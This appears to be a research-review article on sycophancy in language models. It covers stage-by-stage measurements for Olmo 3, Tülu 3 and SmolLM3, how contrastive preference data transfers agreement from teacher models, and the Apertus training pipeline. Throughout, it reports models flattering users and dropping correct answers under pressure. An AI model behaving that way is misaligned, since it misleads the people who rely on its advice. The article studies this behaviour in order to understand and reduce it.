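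Both figures also include agreement with users who were right, whereas the invented user was wrong. The comparisons in which the grader marked exactly one of the two answers as inappropriate agreement are a closer match. Raters chose that answer about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Even in these comparisons, the two answers may have differed in other ways, and raters can prefer a confident, well-written answer despite its flattery. The formula also assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and the developers of commercial models don't publish their β. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the three datasets. Measuring how much flattery preference training adds in practice requires comparing a model before and after that training, as Yang and colleagues have done.

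Comparing the datasets still shows something about raters. In Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, the rater stands in for the person being flattered, and both datasets have much larger margins than Community Alignment.

Shapira and colleagues similarly suspect that people who judge answers to their own questions will train more sycophantic models than independent judges would, partly because someone who shares a misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it. They haven't tested this. The three datasets can't settle it, since they also differ in topics, users and the models that wrote the answers. None of these studies ran the cleaner experiment, which would give the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters and ask one group which answer they would like to receive and the other which would serve the user better.

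The closest experiment to this used a reward model in place of human raters. Sharma and colleagues took the Claude 2 reward model and, without retraining it, added a passage to each conversation where the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. When they used the model to pick the best of several answers, its choices were more truthful than those it made without the added request. Training on raters' judgments had evidently led the model to give some weight to truth, and the user's request increased that weight. A public developer that hires ordinary raters could therefore get a more candid model by changing what it asks them, although how much more candid is unknown.

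## Flattery in openly documented models, stage by stage

Researchers have used models from the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind Olmo, to measure how much preference training increases flattery. The institute publishes versions of its models from before and after each main training stage, along with most of its training data. It has no subscribers to keep, so Olmo 3 and the institute's other model, Tülu 3, are the closest thing to a test of flattery without a motive to retain users.

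Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are an imperfect test of whether removing the commercial motive removes flattery. The versions researchers have followed most closely have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Both also learned partly from companies' models. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta pre-trained on text it hasn't published, so the Allen Institute for AI controlled only the later stages. The institute trained Olmo 3 from scratch, but partly on text written by commercial models. Judging by the dataset names Yang and colleagues list, Olmo 3's mid-training included reasoning generated by Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ.

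### Three models and three measures

Yang and colleagues tested Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B after each main stage of training. SmolLM3 comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For SycEval, they asked the models 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions and had GPT-5.5 write eight objections to each answer. The SycEval score is the share of objections to correct answers that made the model switch to a wrong one. On the Perez opinion test, 50% is neutral. The ELEPHANT score is the average of four rates from the ELEPHANT test. All figures are percentages, and higher means more flattery.

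| | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SycEval** | | | | |
| Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| **Opinion test** | | | | |
| Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| **ELEPHANT** | | | | |
| Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
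| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Most of the flattery was there before preference training began. In every row, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four, and left one unchanged. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training probably isn't the main cause of flattery.

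But three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, the only one of these models that a non-profit trained from start to finish. Preference training made all three of Olmo 3's scores somewhat worse.

The largest late increase came from RLVR, which added 11.7 points to Olmo 3's score on the opinion test. On political questions alone, its agreement with the user rose from 75% to 93%. This is surprising, because a checker that rewards only right answers shouldn't favour agreement. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace the increase to particular data, because the published data for this stage contains questions and rewards but no answers. One guess is that rewarding a model for following requests exactly might also teach it to give the opinion the user seems to want. Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points at the same stage.

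SFT made all three models much firmer about mathematics than their base versions, but not about medicine, a difference that matters for an adviser but is hidden in the SycEval scores. The Tülu 3 base model gave up correct medical answers after 61% of objections, and the SFT version did so after 80%. Preference training then lowered the medical rate in all three families, to 70% for Tülu 3. The final models still gave up 72 to 82% of the time on medical questions.

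### What the ELEPHANT average leaves out

The average in the table combines validation and indirectness on requests for advice, validation on forum posts, and acceptance of the premise in a separate set of statements. The full results for Olmo 3 on advice and forum posts show a larger effect of preference training than the average does. Other readers had blamed the person who wrote each forum post. The first column gives the rates for human answers, which the same AI judge scored.

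| | People | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: validates the asker's feelings | 19.3 | 47.1 | 83.9 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| Advice: avoids direct guidance | 18.7 | 58.8 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 89.8 |
| Advice: accepts the asker's premise | 63.3 | 93.9 | 89.5 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Forum posts: validates the poster's feelings | 6.7 | 19.6 | 74.0 | 87.6 | 82.4 |
| Forum posts: avoids direct guidance | 4.2 | 10.3 | 65.8 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
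| Forum posts: accepts the poster's premise | 64.6 | 95.9 | 87.7 | 70.5 | 74.3 |

On the forum posts, preference training made Olmo 3 more soothing and much more evasive. It also made the model 17 points less likely to accept the poster's premise. The average leaves out evasiveness and premise acceptance, so it understates how much preference training changed the model's advice. At the same stage, Tülu 3 became about 16 points more evasive on the forum posts but hardly any better at questioning premises.

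The base-model figures are the least reliable in the table. Base models often ramble or repeat themselves, so Yang and colleagues counted only coherent answers, which left 36% of Olmo 3's answers to requests for advice and 15% of its answers to forum posts. SFT teaches a model to answer as an assistant, so some of the jump at that stage may come from the model learning to write proper replies. Even so, the final model validates the asker more than four times as often as people do, although its developer gains nothing if the asker comes back.

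### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which data taught the models to flatter. While a model reads text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers took 450 questions from the opinion test and recorded the activations twice for each, once with the answer that agreed with the user and once with the other answer. The average difference gives a direction inside the model:

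v = average of [a(question, agreeing answer) − a(question, disagreeing answer)]

Here a stands for the activations at one chosen layer. To check that v is related to flattery, they added it to the activations while the models answered 20 new prompts. In one, the user plans to propose marriage during a best friend's wedding vows and asks for approval. A judge model rated the answers for flattery from 0 to 100. Adding v raised the average from 23 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for Olmo 3.

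They then scored samples from each training dataset by how far the activations pointed along v:

score of a text = (its average activations − the average for all sampled training text) · v

with v scaled to length one. A score of zero means that the text is typical of the training data, and a positive score means that it points more towards agreement.

| | SFT data | Preference data | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
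|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +0.052 | +0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | +0.014 | +0.001 | 7 |
| SmolLM3 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |

The two kinds of data scored about the same in SmolLM3, and each scored higher in one of the other models. But the models were trained on far more SFT data, and in all three families the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to flattery during SFT.

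The researchers call this only suggestive. To prove that the high-scoring data caused the flattery, they would have to retrain the model without that data and see whether it flattered less. It also isn't certain that the score measures flattery. The highest-scoring dataset for Olmo 3 is a collection of school mathematics problems about invented people. In one, a beef farmer called Mr Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cattle and decides to weigh his own herd. The answer in the dataset just sets out the calculation. The researchers noticed that high-scoring data often contains named people and cheerful words, so the score may partly measure style.

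The ranking of the datasets is also unstable for Tülu 3. Repeating the scoring with a direction from its base model produced a ranking that barely correlated with the original (0.18, compared with 0.91 for Olmo 3).

Counting examples may also overstate the role of the SFT data, because preference training depends on the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so preference training does push towards agreement. A small but consistent difference could matter more than the average score of the data.

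### Approval at second hand

The most important limitation is that commercial chatbots, already trained on people's approval, wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data. If one of them learned from its users' clicks to open with warm validation, a non-profit's model trained on its answers copies the habit. Anyone who examined only the non-profit's training would see the flattery first appear in SFT, before raters had compared any answers.

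So the finding that flattery appears before preference training doesn't rule out approval as a cause. It also can't separate the effects of companies' commercial motives from the ordinary effects of hiring raters.

Yang and colleagues made one preliminary check, with pairs of human replies from Reddit. These replies scored well below both the SFT data and the preference data for all three models, as we would expect if the flattery came from chatbots. But people on Reddit also write in a different style from chatbots, and style affects the score. Comparing the two human replies in each pair avoids this problem. The reply that Reddit users preferred had the higher score in about 52% of pairs, so people's preference for agreement was barely visible.

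Synthetic data can also reach a model before SFT. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development. They gave each model a short moral account, such as one by a person who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves ("wrong" or "acceptable"), then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. At the end of Olmo 3's first stage of pre-training, disagreement made the model drop its verdict 24 percentage points more often than the neutral remark did. The gap was 59 points 2,000 steps into mid-training, the stage when Olmo 3 began training on data that included instructions and answers. Later training of the ordinary chat version narrowed the gap somewhat.

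The Olmo 3 base model was therefore no longer trained only on web pages and books. According to the dataset list, its mid-training text included the SFT data for Tülu 3, rewritten as plain text. The sudden increase fits the idea that models inherit flattery from synthetic data. But Huang and Cai didn't compare synthetic instructions with human ones, and any text in which an assistant does what a user asks might teach a model to defer. The researchers also planted both verdicts for every account, so some of the dropped verdicts were wrong.

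### How neutral data can pass on flattery

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) shows inheritance directly. The experiment used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each correct answer, the model received one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong," none of which suggested another answer. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

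Olmo 3 scored 12.5% after SFT and 31.6% after DPO, its form of preference training. The institute made about half of its 260,000 preference pairs with a shortcut called delta learning, in which a large model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. No person compared the answers, since the large model's answer is usually better. For nearly all the other pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models.

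The score rose to 38.1% when Blank and colleagues repeated the training with only the delta-learning pairs, and to 21.1% with only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. They suspected that Olmo 3 was picking up a difference between the two Qwen models, because the large one gave in to objections about 22 times as often as the tiny one.

The mathematics of DPO suggests how this could happen. DPO treats the model as if it gave each answer y a reward:

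r(y) = β ln(chance of y under the trained model / chance of y under the starting model)

If one model, C, writes every preferred answer and another, R, writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the choices is the logarithm of the ratio between C's probability of writing an answer and R's. Training on this reward makes the student model more like C and less like R in general, including in habits that don't appear in any of the examples. If C gives in to objections at rate s(C) and R at rate s(R), the student's rate should rise with ln(s(C)/s(R)).

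To test this, the researchers trained 15 students from the same SFT version of Olmo 3, using different pairs of teachers. The logarithm explained 76% of the variation in the students' scores. Some of the results were:

| Wrote the preferred answers (its score) | Wrote the rejected answers (its score) | ln of the ratio | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | +3.1 | 38.1% |
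| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | +0.6 | 22.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | +0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The first and last rows use the same prompts and two teachers, with only the labels reversed. The student that learned to prefer the tiny model's answers hardly ever gave in, but it also learned to imitate a bad model, so reversing the labels is not a remedy. Its accuracy on the full question set fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to give a readable answer.

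The other rows suggest that teachers' flattery isn't the whole explanation. Larger models often gave in more in this study, so a student that learns to resemble a larger teacher may become more sycophantic for some other reason. The two Olmo 2 models help separate these possibilities because the smaller one was more sycophantic, and the students' sycophancy tracked their teachers' sycophancy rather than their size. The Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters are counter-evidence, since the larger was slightly less sycophantic, yet the student that preferred its answers gave in far more. This evidence is weak because the two teachers differed by only 1.4 points.

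#### Why reading the data doesn't help

A developer reading through these preference pairs would find almost nothing to remove. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in the dataset in which a user corrected the model on a fact, and the model did not wrongly give in in any of them. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

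These pairs mostly favour the answer that corrects the user, so by the argument about raters they should have made Olmo 3 more candid, but it became less candid. A public developer could therefore approve every example in a dataset and still train a model that gives in to users more easily.

The researchers also used an automatic filter to remove up to 60,000 pairs whose effect on the activations most resembled the change in Olmo 3 during DPO, but this hardly reduced the flattery. In training on random samples, the student's score rose gradually, from 14.3% after 10,000 delta-learning pairs to 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000.

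The contrast between preferred and rejected answers matters more than the preferred answers alone. When the researchers used SFT to train the model on only the preferred answers, the score rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. Six other methods that train on both preferred and rejected answers had at least as much effect as DPO. Blank and colleagues suggest using a judge that picks answers from many models, so that the preferred answers don't all come from one very sycophantic model.

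The experiment is narrower than its title suggests. All the student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test used only factual multiple-choice questions. It didn't measure praise or soothing answers to personal problems. The researchers cite earlier work that found giving in and praising to be separate inside models, so a student may pick up one without the other.

### Whether the two studies conflict

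Yang and colleagues say that preference training plays a minor part in flattery, while Blank and colleagues say that it more than doubled a kind of flattery in the same Olmo 3 model. The main reason seems to be the wording of the objections. In SycEval, every objection names a wrong answer, as in "The answer should be 12." Blank and colleagues also tried six objections of that kind and reported them separately, which makes it possible to compare the studies:

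| | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, objection without an answer | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Olmo 3, objection naming a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Olmo 3, SycEval | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3, objection without an answer | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Tülu 3, objection naming a wrong answer | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |
| Tülu 3, SycEval | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

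After SFT, Olmo 3 already gave in almost every time the user named another answer, so preference training could hardly make that worse, but its behavior could still get much worse when the user only expressed doubt. For Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from a pool of models, all three measures fell during preference training.

The results are therefore compatible, and the claims conflict only if we apply either one to all flattery. Preference training can make a model more or less likely to abandon its answer when a user objects, depending on which models wrote the training answers. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 with answers from the large and tiny Qwen models, its score on objections without an answer rose from 11.4% to 27.0%, while its score on objections that named an answer fell from 71.4% to 59.7%.

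The form of the objections also helps explain why base models gave in 59 to 78% of the time on SycEval but mostly held firm against plain objections in the study by Yao and colleagues. The SycEval objections name an answer, and half of them come before the question, as a note stating what the answer is. These early objections therefore test whether a model defers to a claim in the request, which base models already do.

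Yao and colleagues also explain why the share of changed answers can mislead. They measure how firmly a model holds its answer by a gap:

gap = ln(chance of its own answer) − ln(chance of the suggested answer)

A user's claim reduces this gap by some amount, called the push, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a claim has a push of 1.5. A model that gives its own answer a 50% chance and the suggested answer 25% has a gap of 0.7, so it switches. If the chances are 80% and 10%, the gap is 2.1 and the model doesn't switch, even though the push is the same. Later training generally makes models more confident in their own answers. The fall in Olmo 3's SycEval score from base to SFT, which came from the mathematics questions, could therefore mean that the model became more confident in its mathematics without becoming any less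 inclined to believe the user.

However, when an objection named another answer, most of the fully trained models in this study gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A model that does this is complying with the user rather than weighing the objection.

### Non-profit and commercial models on one measure

Blank and colleagues needed scores for all their teachers, so their study also compares non-profit and commercial models on the same questions:

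| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Objection without an answer | Objection naming a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Allen Institute | 8 | 5.3% | 65.7% |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute | 7 | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Olmo 2 | Allen Institute | 7 | 46.4% | 97.7% |
| Olmo 2 | Allen Institute | 32 | 27.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | 1 | 24.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | 3 | 26.3% | 98.3% |
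| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 8 | 44.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 0.6 | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 4 | 6.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 14 | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 32 | 13.6% | 54.0% |

Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 are the most closely matched pair, because the Allen Institute, a non-profit, and Meta built them from the same base model. After a plain objection, Tülu 3 gave in 5% of the time and Llama 3.1 45%, so a developer can change this behaviour a great deal after pre-training. But non-profits don't necessarily use this freedom to make franker models, since the institute's Olmo 2 7B gave in slightly more often than Llama 3.1. The institute's results range from 5% to 46% and the two companies' from about 1% to 45%, so we can predict very little about how often a model gives in from the type of developer.

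Model size had no consistent effect on how often models gave in, and correcting for it would not produce a clear winner. With plain objections, the largest Llama and Qwen3 models gave in more than the smallest, while the larger Olmo 2 gave in less than the smaller one. When the objection named an answer, the largest model in each family gave in less than the smallest. Between the two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 2 gave in twice as often as Qwen3 to plain objections and about equally often when the user named an answer.

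The questions are also easier than most that people bring to an adviser. The study used only the questions that all 49 models and versions answered correctly, which made up 7% of the original test. A model that is firm about simple facts might be much less firm about a divorce or a business plan.

Anyone can also download and run the company models in the table. Meta and Alibaba don't necessarily earn anything when someone returns to a downloaded copy, so they have less reason to flatter than a company with a subscription chatbot. The table doesn't include the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The Meta study of 14 commercial models included several of those, but no non-profit model. A better test of the commercial motive would give the same requests for advice to large commercial and non-profit models.

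Such a test would need to report more than an average. Huang and Cai found that models from the same base give in to pressure on different questions, depending on their later training. After accounting for the questions on which a model drops its verdict without any pressure, they tried to predict where the final Tülu 3 8B would give in most. Using results from its own version after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using those from a model that another developer had trained from the same base removed only 19%. The pattern also held for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. A public body that adapts an open model therefore can't rely on someone else's test of a related model to show which questions its own model will get wrong under pressure.

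## How the Swiss public model Apertus was trained to answer

Public institutions carried out every stage of Apertus's training. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained version 1.0, and *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) covers version 1.5. The team had no subscribers to keep, but it still relied heavily on models made by companies, both to find example answers and to decide which answers were better.

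| Stage | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | Whose approval could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Existing datasets, some of them conversations with ChatGPT | Existing datasets, with some answers rewritten by open models | The users and raters who shaped those models |
| Verifiable rewards | Not used | Mathematics, code, exact instructions and other tasks | Nobody's directly |
| Scoring of ordinary answers | Skywork reward model | Qwen models with a written rubric | The people and models behind Skywork or Qwen, and the rubric's authors |
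| Charter | Qwen3-32B scores answers on controversial topics | Qwen3.6-27B comments on answers, for the 8B model only | The charter's authors, and whoever shaped Qwen |

### The answers Apertus imitated

Version 1.0 of Apertus learned from about four million example conversations. Nearly 300,000 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so Apertus could have picked up ChatGPT's habits, including any that ChatGPT had learned from people's approval. The team deleted examples containing names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic", partly to keep Apertus from adopting other models' style. Such a filter can catch answers in which a chatbot introduces itself, but it doesn't detect flattery, such as praise for a poor plan.

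The team also excluded datasets from Reddit and Stack Exchange because their licences did not meet its legal standards. Reddit replies had scored low on Yang and colleagues' measure of flattery, perhaps partly because of their style, so a public developer that is careful about copyright may have fewer examples of blunt human writing to train on.

For version 1.5, the team assembled a new mixture of 3.7 million text examples. It no longer includes WildChat's conversations, and about 71% of the examples are mathematics, code and multilingual chat. Other models still wrote many of the answers. In one multilingual collection of 286,000 conversations, some answers named a different model as their author, so the team had three other models write new ones: OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3.5.

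Only about 30,000 of the text examples have three or more turns, so the model was trained on few long conversations in which a user keeps pressing a point and the assistant has to decide whether to give way. The mixture also has 88 questions and answers about the charter, roughly one example in 42,000, down from 226 in version 1.0.

Version 1.5 also learned from images. In RSRCC, one of the image datasets, the right answer to 97.6% of the yes-or-no questions is "yes". Xu and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to lean towards some answers, though they haven't shown that it did. Researchers could mistake a habit of saying yes for flattery if, in their test, agreeing with the user always meant answering "yes".

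### Two sources of reward in version 1.0

For the training after supervised fine-tuning, the team wanted one standard for ordinary requests and another for requests where people's values differ. It used Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, to sort a collection of prompts into uncontroversial ones, which typically have a single right answer, and controversial ones, where the answer depends on one's ideology. The team then added prompts from two other collections to the controversial set, for a total of 380,537 uncontroversial prompts and 72,698 controversial ones. Qwen3-32B's labels matched 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, while any two volunteers agreed with each other 66% of the time.

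A question about whether to apologise to a sister isn't ideological, so it would probably have counted as uncontroversial. In that case, the charter would not have been used directly to judge the answer.

#### The Skywork reward model

For uncontroversial prompts, the team used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Its makers had trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on 26 million pairs of answers that people and AI models had selected together. Rater approval therefore influenced Apertus through Skywork, even if the Swiss team never asked raters to compare answers.

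Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that Skywork ranked highly on tests of reward models in summer 2025. These tests mostly reward correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model can do well on them while still favouring agreement in some cases. Shapira and colleagues found this tendency in three other reward models, and their test would work on Skywork too.

Five open models from Meta and Alibaba generated candidate answers, sometimes with an instruction to be truthful, helpful or honest. Apertus generated ten more for each prompt. The team scored all the answers and kept two per prompt, one that scored higher than every Apertus answer and one that scored lower than most of them.

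#### How QRPO uses the scores

The team trained on these scores with quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), a method related to DPO. DPO needs only to know which of two answers is better, while QRPO gives each answer a reward of its own. That reward is the answer's rank, meaning the share of Apertus's ten answers that score no higher. An answer at least as good as all ten gets 1, and one that beats only half of them gets 0.5. If training worked perfectly, the result would be

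new chance of an answer ∝ starting chance × exp(rank / β)

where β again sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The rule has the same form as the one for ordinary preference training, with the rank in place of the raw score.

Ranks don't show how much higher the reward model scores one answer than another, so a slight bias toward flattery can affect them as much as a strong one. Suppose that four of the ten answers agree with a mistaken user, six correct the user, and they are otherwise about equally good. If the reward model scores agreement slightly higher, the agreeing answers take ranks from 0.7 to 1 and the corrections from 0.1 to 0.6. The average gap is 0.5, the same as if the reward model scored agreement much higher. In practice, answers differ in many other ways, which would mix up the ranks.

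The restraint on the model, set by β, was also weak in theory. β averaged about 0.03 after an adjustment for length. At that value, a gap of 0.1 in rank between two answers would multiply the odds of the better one over the other by about 28. Training probably stopped far short of this, since the team used small learning rates. QRPO and DPO worked about equally well on the 8B model, but QRPO did better on the 70B model, so the team chose it.

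### The charter

The developers wrote the Swiss AI Charter themselves, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. Version 1.0, from August 2025, has 11 articles and is just over two pages long.

Apertus's developers consulted the public after writing the charter. In a survey, 163 Swiss residents read the articles one by one and said how far a chatbot should follow each. Excluding neutral replies, support averaged 97.3% across the articles and was at least 92.6% for every one. Respondents ranked the article on knowledge and reasoning first. The Swiss AI Initiative plans to open the charter to revision by other institutions and the public.

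The survey is weak evidence about flattery, because few people would object to a principle like "writing clear, accurate, and useful responses". A harder test would have been to show respondents a candid answer and a comforting answer to a problem of their own and ask which they preferred. People who ranked facts and sound reasoning first might still have picked the comforting answer.

#### What it requires

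The charter puts factual correctness before style or polish (clause 1.2), and when evidence is insufficient, the model should admit that the answer is unknown instead of guessing (2.5). Under clause 2.8, it should revise a conclusion "when stronger evidence is presented" and explain why. A model that followed this clause closely would hold firm when a user merely repeated an objection, although the clause doesn't cover that case explicitly.

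The clauses on disagreement are more ambiguous. The model can criticise actions and ideas as long as it respects the person (3.2), as a good adviser would. But it should also avoid taking sides too soon (3.7), favour compromises that preserve everyone's dignity (3.9) and put constructive relationships above winning an argument (7.2). The charter never mentions flattery or sycophancy. It comes closest in clause 10.3, under which answers should support people's independence and prevent "unhealthy dependencies".

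Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. Clause 1.2 favours a plain account of the risk. Clause 6.3 says that in fields like finance the model should provide background rather than advice on a specific case, and clause 8.1 warns against paternalism. An answer that only listed some advantages and disadvantages would satisfy most of the charter. ELEPHANT, the test by Cheng and colleagues, would probably mark it as avoiding direct guidance.

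#### Who applied it in version 1.0

Qwen3-32B also judged answers to the controversial prompts. The team gave it the whole charter and instructed it to mark each answer from 1 to 9 without thinking or explaining. They then had the five best answers compared in pairs and used the results in QRPO.

To check this judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in several steps and tested whether the marks fell. This shows whether the judge can detect a decline in quality, but not whether it would choose the candid or the evasive reply to the restaurant question, since both could be well written.

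### AI judges in version 1.5

The team trained version 1.5 of Apertus on 349,300 tasks with verifiable rewards before any preference training. Nobody's approval directly affected the scores on these tasks. But 80,000 of them rewarded the model for following precise instructions, and Olmo 3 had become more likely to echo users' opinions during a similar stage. If training to follow instructions exactly caused that change, which is still a guess, it could have had the same effect on Apertus.

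For preference training, the team switched from the Skywork model to AI judges and from QRPO to DPO. It took the prompts from the collection the Allen Institute prepared for Olmo 3 but discarded the answers and labels.

The team then trained the two sizes of Apertus differently. The 8B model learned from its own answers in a procedure called online DPO. It wrote 12 answers to each prompt, a judge scored them, and training made the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. The same procedure made the 70B model's answers short and brittle, so the team first trained that model on a fixed set of 245,898 pairs of answers from other models.

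#### The rubrics

For the fixed pairs, the team used Qwen3-235B to score every answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, then averaged the four scores. For online DPO, the team used the newer and smaller Qwen3.6-27B to score only helpfulness.

Little in the helpfulness rubric invites flattery. The top mark goes to an answer that is "accurate and in-depth", and the judge should also look for clarity and brevity. The rubric includes none of the values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, that led judges to reward agreement in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. As written, it should favor answers that correct a mistaken user.

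The other three rubrics have weaknesses that matter for an adviser:

- **Truthfulness.** One of the faults the judge looks for is "introducing new facts not aligned with the user's instructions". A correction can do exactly that when the user has got something wrong. The rubric also penalises factual errors, so the judge has to decide which rule applies.
- **Honesty.** "I don't know" gets 3 marks, the same as a confident answer with minor errors, and a correct answer loses a mark for sounding unsure. This sits badly with the charter's clause on admitting ignorance.
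- **Instruction following.** Full marks go to an answer that meets all the user's requirements. If the user asks only for encouragement, that could mean giving it.

The four marks rose and fell together in the team's tests, so the team thought one would be enough for online DPO. Truthfulness had a very slightly better average than helpfulness on three tests of judges, but the team dropped it because it matched the other three marks least closely.

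Marking for helpfulness could have made the judge less accurate. On hard questions designed to catch judges that prefer style to substance, Qwen3-235B picked the better answer 80.4% of the time when marking truthfulness but 67.9% when marking helpfulness. Qwen3.6-27B scored 80.9% with the helpfulness rubric, so changing the judge made up for the loss on this test. The test doesn't show how Qwen3.6-27B treats an answer that agrees with a mistaken user.

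Even with a sound rubric, the scores depend heavily on the judge model's own biases, which Alibaba shaped. Picking the best and worst of 12 answers can also amplify a small bias, as picking the highest-scoring answer did in Shapira and colleagues' tests.

#### A comparison with Olmo 3

Olmo 3 also has some public funding and a documented preference stage. Apertus and Olmo 3 used the same collection of prompts, so they differ mainly in the answers and in how the developers chose between them. Blank and colleagues found that much of Olmo 3's tendency to give in to users came from preference pairs that contrasted a large Qwen model's answer with a tiny one's.

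They recommended choosing answers from many models instead, which is roughly what the Swiss team did for the 70B model. It had 24 models answer every prompt and paired the answer with the highest mark with the one with the lowest. The variety turned out smaller than this suggests:

| | Main sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers | 12 Qwen models | 76% |
| | 6 Mistral models | 20% |
| Rejected answers | EuroLLM-1.7B | 38% |
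| | Phi-4-mini | 19% |
| | Ministral-3-3B | 17% |

The judge wrote 21.6% of the preferred answers, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour its own. In effect, the 70B model learned to resemble large Qwen models and to differ from three small models. Blank and colleagues' formula implies that this would make it more sycophantic if the large models give in to users more often than the small ones. Predicting the effect would require measuring those rates.

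The 8B model is less exposed to this risk because it generated both answers in every pair, so it could not learn differences between two teachers. What it learned at this stage depended on the judge's preferences.

### The charter stage of version 1.5

The last stage, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), uses written comments in place of marks. It has four steps:

1. Apertus answers a prompt.
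2. Qwen3.6-27B reads the answer and the full charter, and writes one or two sentences on how to follow the charter better.
3. An unchanged copy of the model receives the prompt together with the comment. The team records how likely this copy finds each token of the original answer, which shows what the model would have done differently after reading the comment.
4. Training moves the model towards those probabilities when it sees only the prompt.

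So the model learns to answer as if it had already read the comment. The stage took two hours and used 8,354 prompts, all about safety. Those prompts had worked better than three other collections, but they are very different from questions about a marriage or a business plan. The team also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. This method produced answers that followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% compared with 67.4%, but it lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, so the team kept the Qwen judge.

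Only the 8B model went through this stage. In early trials, the stage made the 70B model worse at mathematics, so the team released that model without it. After the release, the team found that a mismatch in the software settings had caused the problem.

These are the scores after each stage, in percent. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4.1 prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The last row for each model shows how often it refused requests that resemble harmful ones, most of which were harmless.

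| | SFT | Verifiable rewards | DPO | Charter stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B model** | | | | |
| Charter test | 33.4 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
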